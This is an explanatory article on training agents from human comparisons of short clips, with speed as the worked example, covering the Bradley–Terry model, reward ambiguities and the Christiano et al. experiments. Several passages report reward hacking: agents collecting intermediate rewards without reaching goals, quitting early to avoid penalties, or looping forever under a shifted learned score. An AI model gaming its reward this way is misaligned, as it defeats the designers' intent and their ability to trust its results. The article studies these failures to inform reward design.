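# Teaching agents speed and other behaviour properties from human comparisons of short clips

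## Agents, clips and reward models: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades what it did, and shifts towards behaviour that gets higher numbers. Engineers usually write a formula for that number. When nobody can write a good formula, people can instead watch pairs of short recordings of the program's behaviour and pick one from each pair. A second program learns from their picks how to grade the rest of the first program's behaviour. Researchers have used this method to teach simulated robots and game characters what to do and how to do it, such as how fast to move.

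### Learning from a reward

Suppose a game designer wants a two-legged character to cross the screen at a brisk walk. The program that controls the character is the agent. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation (such as the angles of the character's joints or the picture on the screen), chooses an action (how hard to turn each joint) and gets a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from observations, and is now usually a neural network. At first the actions are more or less random and the character falls over. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

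What the algorithm tries to raise is the total over an attempt, normally with a discount:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. Because the total matters, a lunge that is very fast for half a second but ends in a fall scores badly. Nothing in the algorithm is specific to walking, so the designer must specify all desired behaviour through the reward.

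If the simulator provides the character's forward velocity $v$, a reward function for speed can be written in one line. A reward of $v$ teaches the character to go as fast as it can, while a reward of $-|v - 1.8|$ teaches it to hold 1.8 metres per second, because the reward is highest at that speed and falls on either side.

It is hard to write a reward formula for a walk that is brisk but natural. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) gives the example of a humanoid in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. Its built-in reward is a carefully designed weighted sum of factors such as speed and control force. An agent that maximises this sum runs at the specified speed, but in an unnatural way. People can recognise a natural gait but cannot write down what makes it natural. A formula also fails when the only input is pixels, because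 somebody would first have to work out speed from a moving picture with a scrolling background and perhaps a moving camera.

Engineers can patch the formula. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, describe ordinary practice as informal trial and error, in which engineers change the reward, retrain the agent, look at the result and change the reward again. Each patch may open a loophole for the agent to exploit, a problem usually called reward hacking. For example, a bonus for long strides, added to make our character look more relaxed, might well make it leap. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

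A demonstration can replace the formula if someone can give one. Few people can steer a simulated body joint by joint, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often demonstrate something other than what they want the machine to do. It is much easier to look at two walks and choose one.

### The three-part loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of the method that later papers cite most often. This version has three parts, which run at the same time and use one another's output.

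In the first part, the agent acts in the game and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy. In the second, a program cuts clips of a second or two from the recordings and shows them in pairs to a human rater. The rater can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair. The third part uses the answers to train a reward model, another neural network, which gives each moment of behaviour a score. Training adjusts these scores until the clips that raters chose tend to have the higher totals. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, to turn the difference between two totals into a probability of being chosen. The agent then uses the scores as its reward, which changes its behaviour and produces new clips to compare.

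For the walking character, the first pairs of clips would mostly show it on the floor, and a rater would pick the clip in which it came closer to standing. The reward model would learn to score upright postures higher, and the agent would learn to stand. Later pairs would show it shuffling and stumbling, and eventually walking with different gaits, so the rater would compare pace only once the character could walk.

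The reward model is needed because an agent of this kind may require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people have time to grade. In Christiano and colleagues' work, raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that keeping the reward model separate also lets researchers evaluate it before or apart from any agent.

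### Preference labels and property labels

A preference label answers the question "Which clip do you prefer?", while a property label answers a question such as "Which clip is faster?" The two labels agree when a designer wants only top speed, but they can differ when the designer wants a brisk walk. If one clip shows the character sprinting and the other shows it walking briskly, that designer would prefer the walk but label the sprint as faster.

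A preference label reflects everything the rater cares about, such as pace, posture, smoothness and whether the character is about to fall. A property label concerns a single behaviour property, a feature of the movement that people can name and that can be stronger or weaker, such as speed or step length. Two raters with different tastes should still agree about which clip is faster, so property labels are easier to pool and reuse. Guan and colleagues keep the usual formula for learning from comparisons but assume that a named property, rather than a hidden preference, determines which clip the rater chooses. The trained network then gives any clip a property score, a number for how strongly the clip shows the property. In their scheme, the agent's builders normally supply the property labels once, and later users only ask for more or less of the property.

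Written instructions can turn a preference question partly or wholly into a question about speed. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen", which is a preference question. But for a simulated runner named Cheetah, the instructions said that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible, so contractors were effectively comparing speed. For another robot, Ant, standing upright came first and speed only broke ties. An Ant label therefore carries information about speed only when the two clips tie on standing upright, and reusing all the Ant labels as speed labels would introduce errors.

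The other distinction is between the goal of moving as fast as possible, which means increasing speed without limit, and the goal of moving at a given speed, which means reaching that speed and holding it. A reward model that has learned only "faster is better" will make the agent sprint when it should walk briskly. The designer can avoid this with either kind of label, but in different ways.

| | As fast as possible | At a given speed |
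|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | The rater picks the faster clip, and the agent maximises the learned score | The rater picks the clip closer to the wanted pace, and the learned score peaks at that pace |
| Property labels | The rater picks the faster clip, and the agent maximises the property score | The rater still picks the faster clip, but the agent earns reward for matching a target score |

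Guan and colleagues use the bottom-right route. Their example is a household robot with targets of −1.5 for softness of movement and 2.0 for step size, and the reward should lead the robot to movements that score close to those values. The scores are in the model's own units rather than physical units such as metres per second, so somebody has to find out, by looking or measuring, which speed score corresponds to a brisk walk. The top-right route needs no such calibration, but its labels apply to only one pace, so the raters have to start again if the designer later decides that the character should stroll.

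### Why comparisons and not ratings

Earlier methods took numbers from people directly. In one framework, TAMER, which *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* applied to a physical robot, a trainer gives numeric signals of approval and disapproval. Numeric ratings need a steady scale. A rater may give a walk seven out of ten in the first minute but five after an hour of watching better walks, and another rater may never give sevens. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that even a thumbs-up can mean different things to different people. They also note that ratings are poor at putting close items in order, while comparisons do this well. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly for consistency. They found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on tasks of continuous movement.

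It is less certain that comparisons are also less work. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes their popularity to an assumption that people find them easier. But in a study with 20 participants and three simulated robots, *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that people gave about 14 ratings a minute and only 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison covers two clips, so participants still got through more clips per minute when comparing (about 17).

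Kharyal and colleagues argue more strongly for ratings. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a rating on a ten-point scale can carry a little over three. A rater who only compares clips also can't say that both are bad. Given the same number of answers, their rating method matched or beat three comparison methods on six simulated tasks. However, a program generated all of those answers from the simulator's reward, so the ratings had none of the drift that causes problems with human ratings. Their test with people had eight participants and compared the method only with another rating method.

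For speed, the older argument for comparisons still looks good. Hardly anyone can watch a cartoon figure for two seconds and give its speed in any unit, but saying which of two figures is faster requires no unit. Ratings and comparisons can also work together. Goldberger and Rudi suggest using ratings early on to roughly separate the good from the bad, then comparisons to order the close contenders.

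### Where the method came from

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* brought preference learning into reinforcement learning to widen the kinds of feedback an agent can learn from. *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, came out of swarm robotics, where a designer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what any single robot should do, and so can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour. In their method, the robot showed a complete run to an expert, who ranked it against earlier runs. The system learned from the rankings to estimate the value of a run, used that estimate to search for a better policy, and showed the expert the result. In a maze task, the robot reached its goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with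 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly. This was early evidence that a learned model of the expert's preferences saves the expert's time, although the "expert" here followed a fixed rule that ranked runs by how near the robot got to the goal or how soon it got there.

Two methods published in 2012 were designed to need less from the expert. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag) chose each new demonstration by how useful the expert's ranking of it would be, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli) shortened the demonstrations to clips. The expert saw two clips that began from the same situation and said which was closer to the desired behaviour. On one task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, 50 well-chosen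 pairs worked as well as more than 500 random ones. All the answers came from a program that already had a good policy.

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) observed in *Programming by Feedback* that using short clips requires somebody to know which starting situations are worth looking at. They kept long demonstrations and modelled the user's mistakes. In their model, the user always answers correctly if two demonstrations differ in value by more than some threshold. Below that threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls linearly towards one half as the difference shrinks. Simulated users made more errors when the system underestimated their competence, because it then learned more slowly and showed them demonstrations that were harder to tell apart.

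Christiano and colleagues combined these approaches by learning a reward, as Akrour's group had, and using short clips, as Wilson's group had. They also introduced non-expert human raters and large neural networks. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, with less than ten times the human time, because people can judge a clip in seconds but need longer for a whole run.

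### Speed as a test case

The method is most useful where no formula exists for the desired behaviour, but that is also where it is hardest to tell whether it worked. Christiano and colleagues could evaluate their novel behaviours only by stating the goal in words and having a person judge the result. Speed is easier to check because the simulator records it exactly. Researchers can hide that record from the agent, let it learn from comparisons alone, and then check the result against the record. In the racing game Enduro, the same team blacked out the score and speedometer on the screen so that the network could not read them.

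The record also makes it possible to use a scripted rater, a program that answers comparisons from the simulator's own measurements. Most of the early experiments used one. A scripted rater can easily answer thousands of questions, but its success is weak evidence that people could see the same differences or would have the patience to answer as many questions. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of the literature from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed methods had been tested on people other than their authors.

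With human raters there are three things to check against the measured speed:

- **The raters.** How often is the clip they called faster really the faster one, and how does that change as the two speeds get closer? Camera angle, leg movement and the size of the character could all mislead them.
- **The reward model.** Does it put new clips, which no rater has seen, in the right order of speed? A model can fit every answer it trained on and still have learned a cue that merely goes along with speed, such as a forward lean.
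- **The trained agent.** Does it move at the speed the designer asked for? Training pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores highly, which may include movements unlike any in the clips. If the model has learned to score the lean, the agent may end up leaning steeply and going nowhere.

A good result on one check does not guarantee a good result on the next. The reward model can learn a wrong cue even when raters are accurate, and a model that orders ordinary clips correctly can still fail on the unusual ones that strong optimisation can produce. Conversely, scattered rater mistakes may average out over many comparisons, and the agent may still reach the right speed. Readers cannot tell which of these happened if a study reports only the agent's final speed.

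## What a comparison says about speed: the mathematics

A rater picks one of two clips without scoring either, but the reward model has to give every moment of behaviour a numerical score. The Bradley–Terry model makes it possible to learn these scores from raters' choices, and its form determines what a designer can infer about speed from the scores.

### From scores to probabilities, and back

Take a clip of $k$ steps. At step $t$ the agent observes $o_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and the reward model gives that step a score $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$. The clip's total is the sum of its step scores:

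$$S = \hat r(o_0, a_0) + \hat r(o_1, a_1) + \dots + \hat r(o_{k-1}, a_{k-1})$$

For two clips with totals $S_1$ and $S_2$, the probability that the rater chooses clip 1 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

where $\succ$ means "chosen over" and $e$ is about 2.718. The second form shows that only the difference between the totals matters. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as the first total pulls ahead. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

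Suppose the question is "Which clip is faster?", each clip lasts 1.5 seconds, and the step scores add up to $v$ per second for a runner moving at $v$ metres per second. A clip's total score is then $1.5v$, the distance covered in metres, so clips at 2, 3 and 4 m/s score 3, 4.5 and 6. The formula predicts that a rater will pick the faster clip with probability 0.82 when the speeds differ by 1 m/s and 0.95 when they differ by 2 m/s.

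Training runs this calculation in reverse. It starts from the answers and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big]$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons so far. The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ if the rater chose clip 1, $(0, 1)$ for clip 2, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. Each choice therefore adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For the 2 and 3 m/s clips, a correct answer adds 0.20 and a wrong one 1.70. A tie adds least when the two totals are equal, so fitting ties brings the totals closer together. A model that always predicts 50:50 adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, per answer, which is a useful benchmark for any model meant to predict raters' choices.

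The plain formula implies that raters almost never make mistakes on easy pairs. Real raters press the wrong key or look away, and they do so about as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the corrected probability is

$$P'(1 \succ 2) = 0.9 \, P(1 \succ 2) + 0.05$$

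| Speeds compared | Gap in totals | Chance of choosing the faster clip | With the correction | Loss from a wrong answer | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 m/s, or 3 and 4 m/s | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| 2 and 4 m/s | 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 3.05 | 2.38 |
| 0 and 6 m/s | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.95 | 9.00 | 2.99 |

The correction hardly changes the predictions for close pairs, but it matters a great deal in the bottom row. Without it, one accidental wrong answer about a standing figure and a sprinter adds as much to the loss as 45 correct answers on close pairs, and training would push all the scores closer together to reduce that one loss. With it, no single answer can add more than about 3. The 10% figure is an assumption, not a measured error rate. Akrour and colleagues' *Programming by Feedback* uses a different error model, in which mistakes stop once two demonstrations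 differ by enough.

### What the answers leave open

Even unlimited answers would not determine the scores completely. Adding 100 to every step score raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so their difference and every predicted probability stay the same. In the example, the answers show that 4 m/s scores 1.5 more than 3 m/s, but not where zero lies. Programmers have to choose the zero point themselves, and Christiano and colleagues shift the scores so that their average is zero.

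The choice of constant is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, because it then adds the same total to each one. It can ruin training if an attempt can end early. Suppose the average clip runs at 3 m/s, so that a score with average zero gives $v - 3$ per second. A beginner that can manage only 2 m/s loses a point for every second it stays upright, and would do better to fall over and end the attempt. Adding 3 to the score fits the raters' answers equally well, but the agent then gains by staying upright at any speed.

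*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar case. An agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so it should get there quickly. If the learned score has shifted up to plus one per step, the best policy is never to reach the goal. In the paper's grid-world tasks, which end at a goal, the standard method performed catastrophically without a repair. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks. Instead of ending the attempt when the agent fell, they gave it a penalty that it had to learn about from the comparisons.

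The scale of the scores is also uncertain, because two explanations fit the same answers. A rater who picks the faster clip 82% of the time may see a large difference and answer carelessly, or see a small difference and answer carefully. Writing the rater's consistency as $\beta$ makes this visible:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (S_1 - S_2)}}$$

Doubling $\beta$ and halving every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the usual formula sets $\beta$ to 1 by convention. As a result, scores from two groups of raters are not in the same units unless both groups are equally consistent. The scale doesn't change which policy is best, but it affects how the learning algorithm behaves, so Christiano and colleagues rescale the scores to a fixed spread.

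A rater who never errs gives less information about the sizes of differences than one who sometimes does. If an error-prone rater picks the higher-scoring clip 82% of the time in one pair and 95% in another, the second gap is larger. A perfect rater picks it 100% of the time in both, so scores of 2, 3 and 4 for the three clips fit no better than 2, 3 and 100. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved more generally that unlimited answers with Bradley–Terry errors reveal how far apart rewards are, while error-free answers reveal only their order.

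Knowing the order of outcomes is not enough when the agent has to take risks. Knox and colleagues show this with a gamble in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. A perfect rater ranks the three outcomes the same way whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only at 11. For a runner, the gamble might be a lunge that either gains ground or ends in a stumble.

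Error-free answers, such as those from scripted raters, also cause a practical problem. If the better item always wins, training can always reduce the loss further by widening the gap between the scores, so the scores grow without limit unless something else restrains them. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes this problem in a study of how to build comparison data for language models.

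Relying heavily on the information in errors would be unwise, though. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends on errors having exactly the assumed form. If a rater's mistakes come from an awkward camera angle, the model will treat them as evidence that the two speeds are close.

### Clips of different lengths

When one clip is longer than the other, the zero point no longer cancels. Adding $c$ to every step score raises the total of a 30-step clip by $30c$ and that of a 20-step clip by $20c$. This changes the predicted probability that a rater prefers the longer clip, so the answers carry information about $c$. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between clips of every length, including empty ones, determine both the zero point and the scale, provided that raters make errors with the probabilities the formula gives.

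This works only if raters judge by the total, which they have no reason to do when asked which clip is faster. For example, if one clip shows one second at 4 m/s and another shows two seconds at 3 m/s, a score of $v$ per second gives totals of 4 and 6, which are the distances covered in metres. The formula therefore gives the first clip a probability of only 0.12 of being chosen, although any attentive rater would call it faster.

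No choice of step scores fixes this. If a step at 3 m/s scores above zero, a long enough clip at that speed will have a higher total than a short one at 4 m/s. If it scores below zero, a long enough clip at 3 m/s will have a lower total than a short one at 2 m/s. The simplest fixes are to cut the clips to equal length or to divide each total by the number of steps. Guan and colleagues allow clips of different lengths, because different ways of performing a movement take different times, but they still add up the step scores. They cap each total between −20 and 20 to keep the arithmetic stable, which does not remove the effect of length.

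### The fastest agent or a brisk one

The score in the worked example rises with speed, so it is higher for a sprint than for a brisk walk, and changing its zero point or scale won't reverse that order. If the agent learns to run at 6 m/s, its total score over 1.5 seconds is 9, even though no rater has seen a clip that fast.

If the designer wants a brisk pace, the score must peak at that pace. For a target of 3 m/s, one such score for a clip is $-1.5\,|v - 3|$. Clips at 2, 3 and 4 m/s then score −1.5, 0 and −1.5. A rater should choose the 3 m/s clip over either of the others with probability 0.82, and should choose between the 2 and 4 m/s clips with equal probability. Under the rising score, the rater would choose the 4 m/s clip over the 2 m/s clip 95% of the time, so this one pair of clips is enough to tell the two goals apart.

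The rater has to know which question to answer. In Enduro, Christiano and colleagues normally gave raters the goal of passing as many cars as possible. For an "even mode", the goal was to avoid both passing and being passed, so raters' preference peaks at the speed of the surrounding traffic. If raters only label which clip is faster, the designer has to set a target score instead.

Comparisons can locate a rater's preferred speed efficiently. If the rater likes clips less the further they are from that speed, choosing 2 m/s over 3 m/s means that the preferred speed lies below the midpoint, 2.5. The next pair can be centred near 2, and each further answer narrows the range. A tie between 2 and 4 m/s also helps, because it places the preferred speed near 3. This assumes that the rater dislikes "too slow" and "too fast" equally. If a character looks silly at 2 m/s but only hurried at 4, the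 two clips won't tie even if the preferred speed is 3, and the midpoint rule will be inaccurate.

### Scoring each step or the whole clip

Adding up step scores suits speed well because the distance covered in a clip is the sum of the distances covered in its steps. It also gives the agent a reward at every step, which makes it easier for the learning algorithm to identify which actions helped. Each step still has to contain enough information about speed. A simulated robot's observations can include its velocity, but a single frame from a game does not show how fast anything is moving. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model four consecutive frames at a time.

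Although the model scores single steps, raters should compare clips rather than single frames. When Christiano and colleagues replaced clips of about 1.5 seconds with single frames on the simulated robots, performance changed greatly, and they judged that matching the original results would take many more comparisons. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in a short clip. Beyond a certain clip length, rating time grew in proportion to length, so the team looked for the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips taught the model more per answer but less per frame, because one answer covers all the frames.

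Some properties cannot be added up in this way. Smoothness depends on how one movement follows another, and a limp shows up only when the left step is compared with the right. In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) argue that single steps cannot capture the strength of any behaviour property, and they criticise Guan and colleagues' step-by-step reward as short-sighted. Their own network is a transformer, which processes a whole sequence at once. It reads the entire clip and produces one strength for each property, such as speed, stride or how human the movement looks. These strengths replace the totals in the Bradley–Terry formula. A clip's length no longer inflates its score automatically, because nothing is summed.

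A sum over frames measures speed well when the clips are equally long, so the general claim is too strong for speed. Stride is a borderline case. Guan and colleagues class step size as a feature visible at a single moment, presumably when the feet are furthest apart, and softness of movement as one that extends over time. But a sum counts every frame, including those in which the legs pass each other, so it can confuse long strides with legs that stay apart. A short history of frames may be enough to judge smoothness, but judging rhythm, symmetry or whether the movement "looks human" requires the whole clip.

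| Property | What the score has to take in |
|---|---|
| Speed | One step with velocity, or a few frames |
| Step length | The moment when the feet are furthest apart, ideally a full stride |
| Smoothness or softness | Several consecutive steps |
| Limp, rhythm, human-like gait | The whole clip |

Whole-clip scoring gives the agent one number for dozens of actions, without showing which of them made the walk smooth. A designer must either train a second model to spread the score over the steps or use the score to choose between complete planned movements.

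### Judging decisions instead of totals

Adding up step scores also implies that raters do not care when things happen. A runner who speeds up from 2 to 4 m/s covers the same distance as one who slows from 4 to 2, so the formula predicts a tie. Many people would prefer the first, because that runner is moving faster at the end.

Knox and colleagues built a rival model on this idea. In it, people judge how good the agent's decisions were, which the model measures by regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent could still collect from situation $s$ if it acted perfectly from then on. When actions have predictable results, a clip's regret is

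$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

A clip's regret is the best total available at its start, minus the sum of the reward collected in the clip and the best total still available at its end. Regret is zero if every action was the best one and positive otherwise. The formula for the probability of choosing clip 1 is the same as before, with $\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1$ in place of the difference in totals.

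Their example has two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, so it has lost no reward. The other scrapes the wall as it swerves to avoid a crash, so it loses a little. Summed reward ranks the car about to crash higher, while regret ranks the one that escaped higher, as most people presumably would.

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge the routes of a delivery van on a grid. The van gained 50 dollars at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and paid a dollar or two per move. Participants learned the rules by playing, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 answers from 50 people. On answers held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed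 reward, people still tended to choose the route that had improved the van's prospects.

Regret clearly predicts these choices better, but neither model predicts them well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 means it gave people's actual choices a probability of about 0.57 on a typical answer, compared with 0.54 for the summed-reward model. With about 90 answers or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had also collected a second batch of pairs purely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

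A rater's choice between two clips depends on the question. If one clip shows a runner at 4 m/s tipping into a fall and the other shows a runner at 2 m/s regaining balance, a rater will pick the first when asked which is faster but may well pick the second when asked which is better. Property labels should therefore fit the summed score more closely than preference labels do, although the delivery study did not test this. When both runners are moving steadily and neither is about to fall, their prospects barely change during the clip, so the two models give almost the same ranking.

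The regret model also makes the strong assumption that raters know what perfect behaviour looks like. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object that people's beliefs about the future are often wrong. Suppose a rater mistakenly thinks that a forward lean always leads to a sprint, and so prefers clips with a lean. A system that assumes the rater's beliefs are correct will conclude that leaning is valuable in itself. Marklund and Van Roy instead add the rater's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong, to the summed reward, and learn the two parts separately. They prove that this recovers the rater's goal under certain conditions, and simulations with mistaken raters support this.

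They also cite Christiano and colleagues' results as a sign that real people look ahead, because the learned scores favoured behaviour that usually came before high reward. This is weak support because Christiano and colleagues offered this explanation for runs with 1,400 answers from a scripted rater, which counted only the reward inside each clip.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the summed formula works as often as it does, even if people judge by regret. Fitting the formula to regret-based answers produces a score for how much worse each action is than the best one available. An agent that maximises this score still picks the best actions, and it learns faster because the score at each step already reflects the long-term consequences.

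The danger again comes from the zero point. If errors in the learned score make some repeatable cycle of behaviour worth more than zero, the agent can repeat it forever and never finish. If every cycle is worth less than zero, the agent will hurry to end the attempt. Treating the learned score as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and this rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those 75. Extending the clips with zero-reward steps after an attempt ends reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

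Raters can also be influenced to judge clips in the way the formula assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to shift people towards either summed reward or regret. Showing people the relevant figures worked for both models, but it requires a reward formula that designers normally lack. Training people to apply one of the models also worked for both, although in a follow-up on a new task the effect disappeared for one model, possibly because people were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some cases and not in others. Asking "Which clip is faster?" also changes the wording, and is more direct than asking people to think in terms of regret.

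### How many answers an ordering takes

Because a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, it can at best halve the number of possibilities. This puts a floor under the number of answers that any method needs. There are $200!$ ways to put 200 clips in order of speed ($200 \times 199 \times \dots \times 1$), and

$$\log_2(200!) \approx 1245$$

Fully ordering 200 clips therefore takes at least about 1,245 answers. Inserting each clip into the sorted list by repeated halving comes close to this minimum. It takes at most 1,345 answers, far fewer than the 19,900 possible pairs. These figures assume a perfect rater. A rater who is right only 82% of the time supplies at most 0.31 bits per answer, which raises the minimum to roughly 4,000 answers.

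A reward model can manage with far fewer comparisons because it scores all 200 clips with the same function. If that function only multiplied a clip's true speed by a constant, one correct answer would show whether the constant is positive, and that would determine the order of all 200 clips. A real network starts with joint angles or pixels and has to learn which combination of them amounts to speed. The number of answers it needs then depends mostly on how many combinations it has to rule out, and much less on the number of clips. This is how 700 comparisons could be enough to train a simulated robot, even with thousands of possible clips.

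Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, quantify how much knowing the items' positions reduces the number of comparisons needed to rank them. They assume that each item has a known position in a space of $d$ dimensions, and that the rater ranks items by their distance from an unknown favourite point. The number of possible orders then grows roughly as $n^{2d}$ for $n$ items, instead of $n!$. A preferred speed is the one-dimensional case. For 200 clips of known speed, only 19,901 orders are possible, and about 15 answers can single out the right one. With three dimensions, such as speed, step length and bounce, at least about 40 answers are needed.

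These small numbers depend on choosing each pair based on earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak show that a method using random pairs would need a large share of all possible comparisons to find the exact order. Random pairs can still be useful, because a designer rarely needs the exact order. If speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 6 m/s, a hundred random pairs answered correctly would usually identify a preferred speed near the middle to within 0.1 m/s.

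The pairs also have to link the whole range of speeds. Pukdee and colleagues describe two conditions that determine how much a model can learn from a set of comparisons. The items in each pair need to be far enough apart to make the answer clear, and the pairs need to overlap enough to connect all the items. These conditions can conflict. If raters compare only crawls with sprints, every answer is easy but none ranks the walks. If they compare walks only with walks and sprints only with sprints, the answers don't show which group is faster, and the model has to generalise from the pattern it learned within each group. It may have learned forward lean instead of speed, and only a pair in which the slower runner leans further will reveal the mistake.

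## Experiments in which people taught an agent one behaviour

Christiano and colleagues ran the first large test of the method with people. They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that had a built-in reward, hid the reward from the agent and trained it only on comparisons. They then used the hidden reward to measure what the agent had learned. On each task, they could compare an agent trained by human raters with one trained by a scripted rater that used the built-in reward, and with one that received this reward directly.

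### Contractors as teachers

Most of the raters were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They read a sentence or two about each task, and those rating Atari games also played the game for five minutes beforehand. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, so teaching one task took 30 minutes to 5 hours. They were instructed to judge only what happened in the clip. This brings their answers closer to the summed-score formula, because a rater who follows the rule gives no credit for what is about to happen.

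With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well on all eight tasks as they did with the built-in reward. Answers from people ranged from half as useful as scripted answers to equally useful, depending on the task.

The Atari games were harder. Raters answered 5,500 questions per game, and the agents usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted answers, or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted answers. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 scripted answers, which were error-free, taught the agent about as well as the game score did, but in Breakout and Space Invaders agents trained on scripted answers never did as well as those trained on the score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people did worse than the script because they made mistakes, because contractors on the same run disagreed, and because they worked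 in bursts, which concentrated the answers on a few kinds of situation.

The work was cheap. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

### Top speed and keeping pace

Two of the robots, Cheetah and Swimmer, had the goal of moving right as fast as possible. The team had removed the built-in penalty for large joint forces because a viewer can't see those forces, so both rewards essentially measured forward speed.

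One author rated the Cheetah clips because time was short. Contractors rated the Swimmer clips, so Swimmer is better evidence that people outside the team can teach speed. For both robots, the team reported how much reward the trained agent earned, but not how often the rater had picked the faster clip or how well the reward model ranked new clips.

Enduro's "even mode", in which the car should stay level with traffic, is the clearest early case of teaching an agent a pace instead of a top speed. The researchers gave roughly 1,300 answers themselves, and an empty road was also acceptable. The speedometer was hidden, so the agent had to judge its pace from the moving picture. After 4 million frames of play, it stayed almost exactly level with other moving cars for a substantial part of each attempt, but changes in the background confused it, apparently because the reward model's scores depended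 partly on how the scenery looked. The researchers described the driving but gave no figure for the remaining difference in speed.

Matthew Rahtz, a programmer who rebuilt the system independently, got the same behaviour. In the code release *learning from human preferences*, Rahtz describes a run of about two and a half hours. In the first hour, Rahtz made 500 comparisons of clips from an agent that drove at random. The reward model then trained on these comparisons for half an hour, and the agent trained for a final hour while Rahtz kept comparing clips. Rahtz limited the length of each attempt so that the weather never changed, which avoided the weakness the original team reported. Rahtz also points out that a user gives enough answers to cover nearly every position the car can take on the track. The reward model may therefore have memorised good positions without learning anything general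 about pace.

### Backflips and running on one leg

The researchers also acted as raters for two behaviours that had no built-in reward. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, and Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Each took less than an hour of human time. Moving forward on one leg combines a movement goal with a posture goal, and the raters could express both in a single choice between clips.

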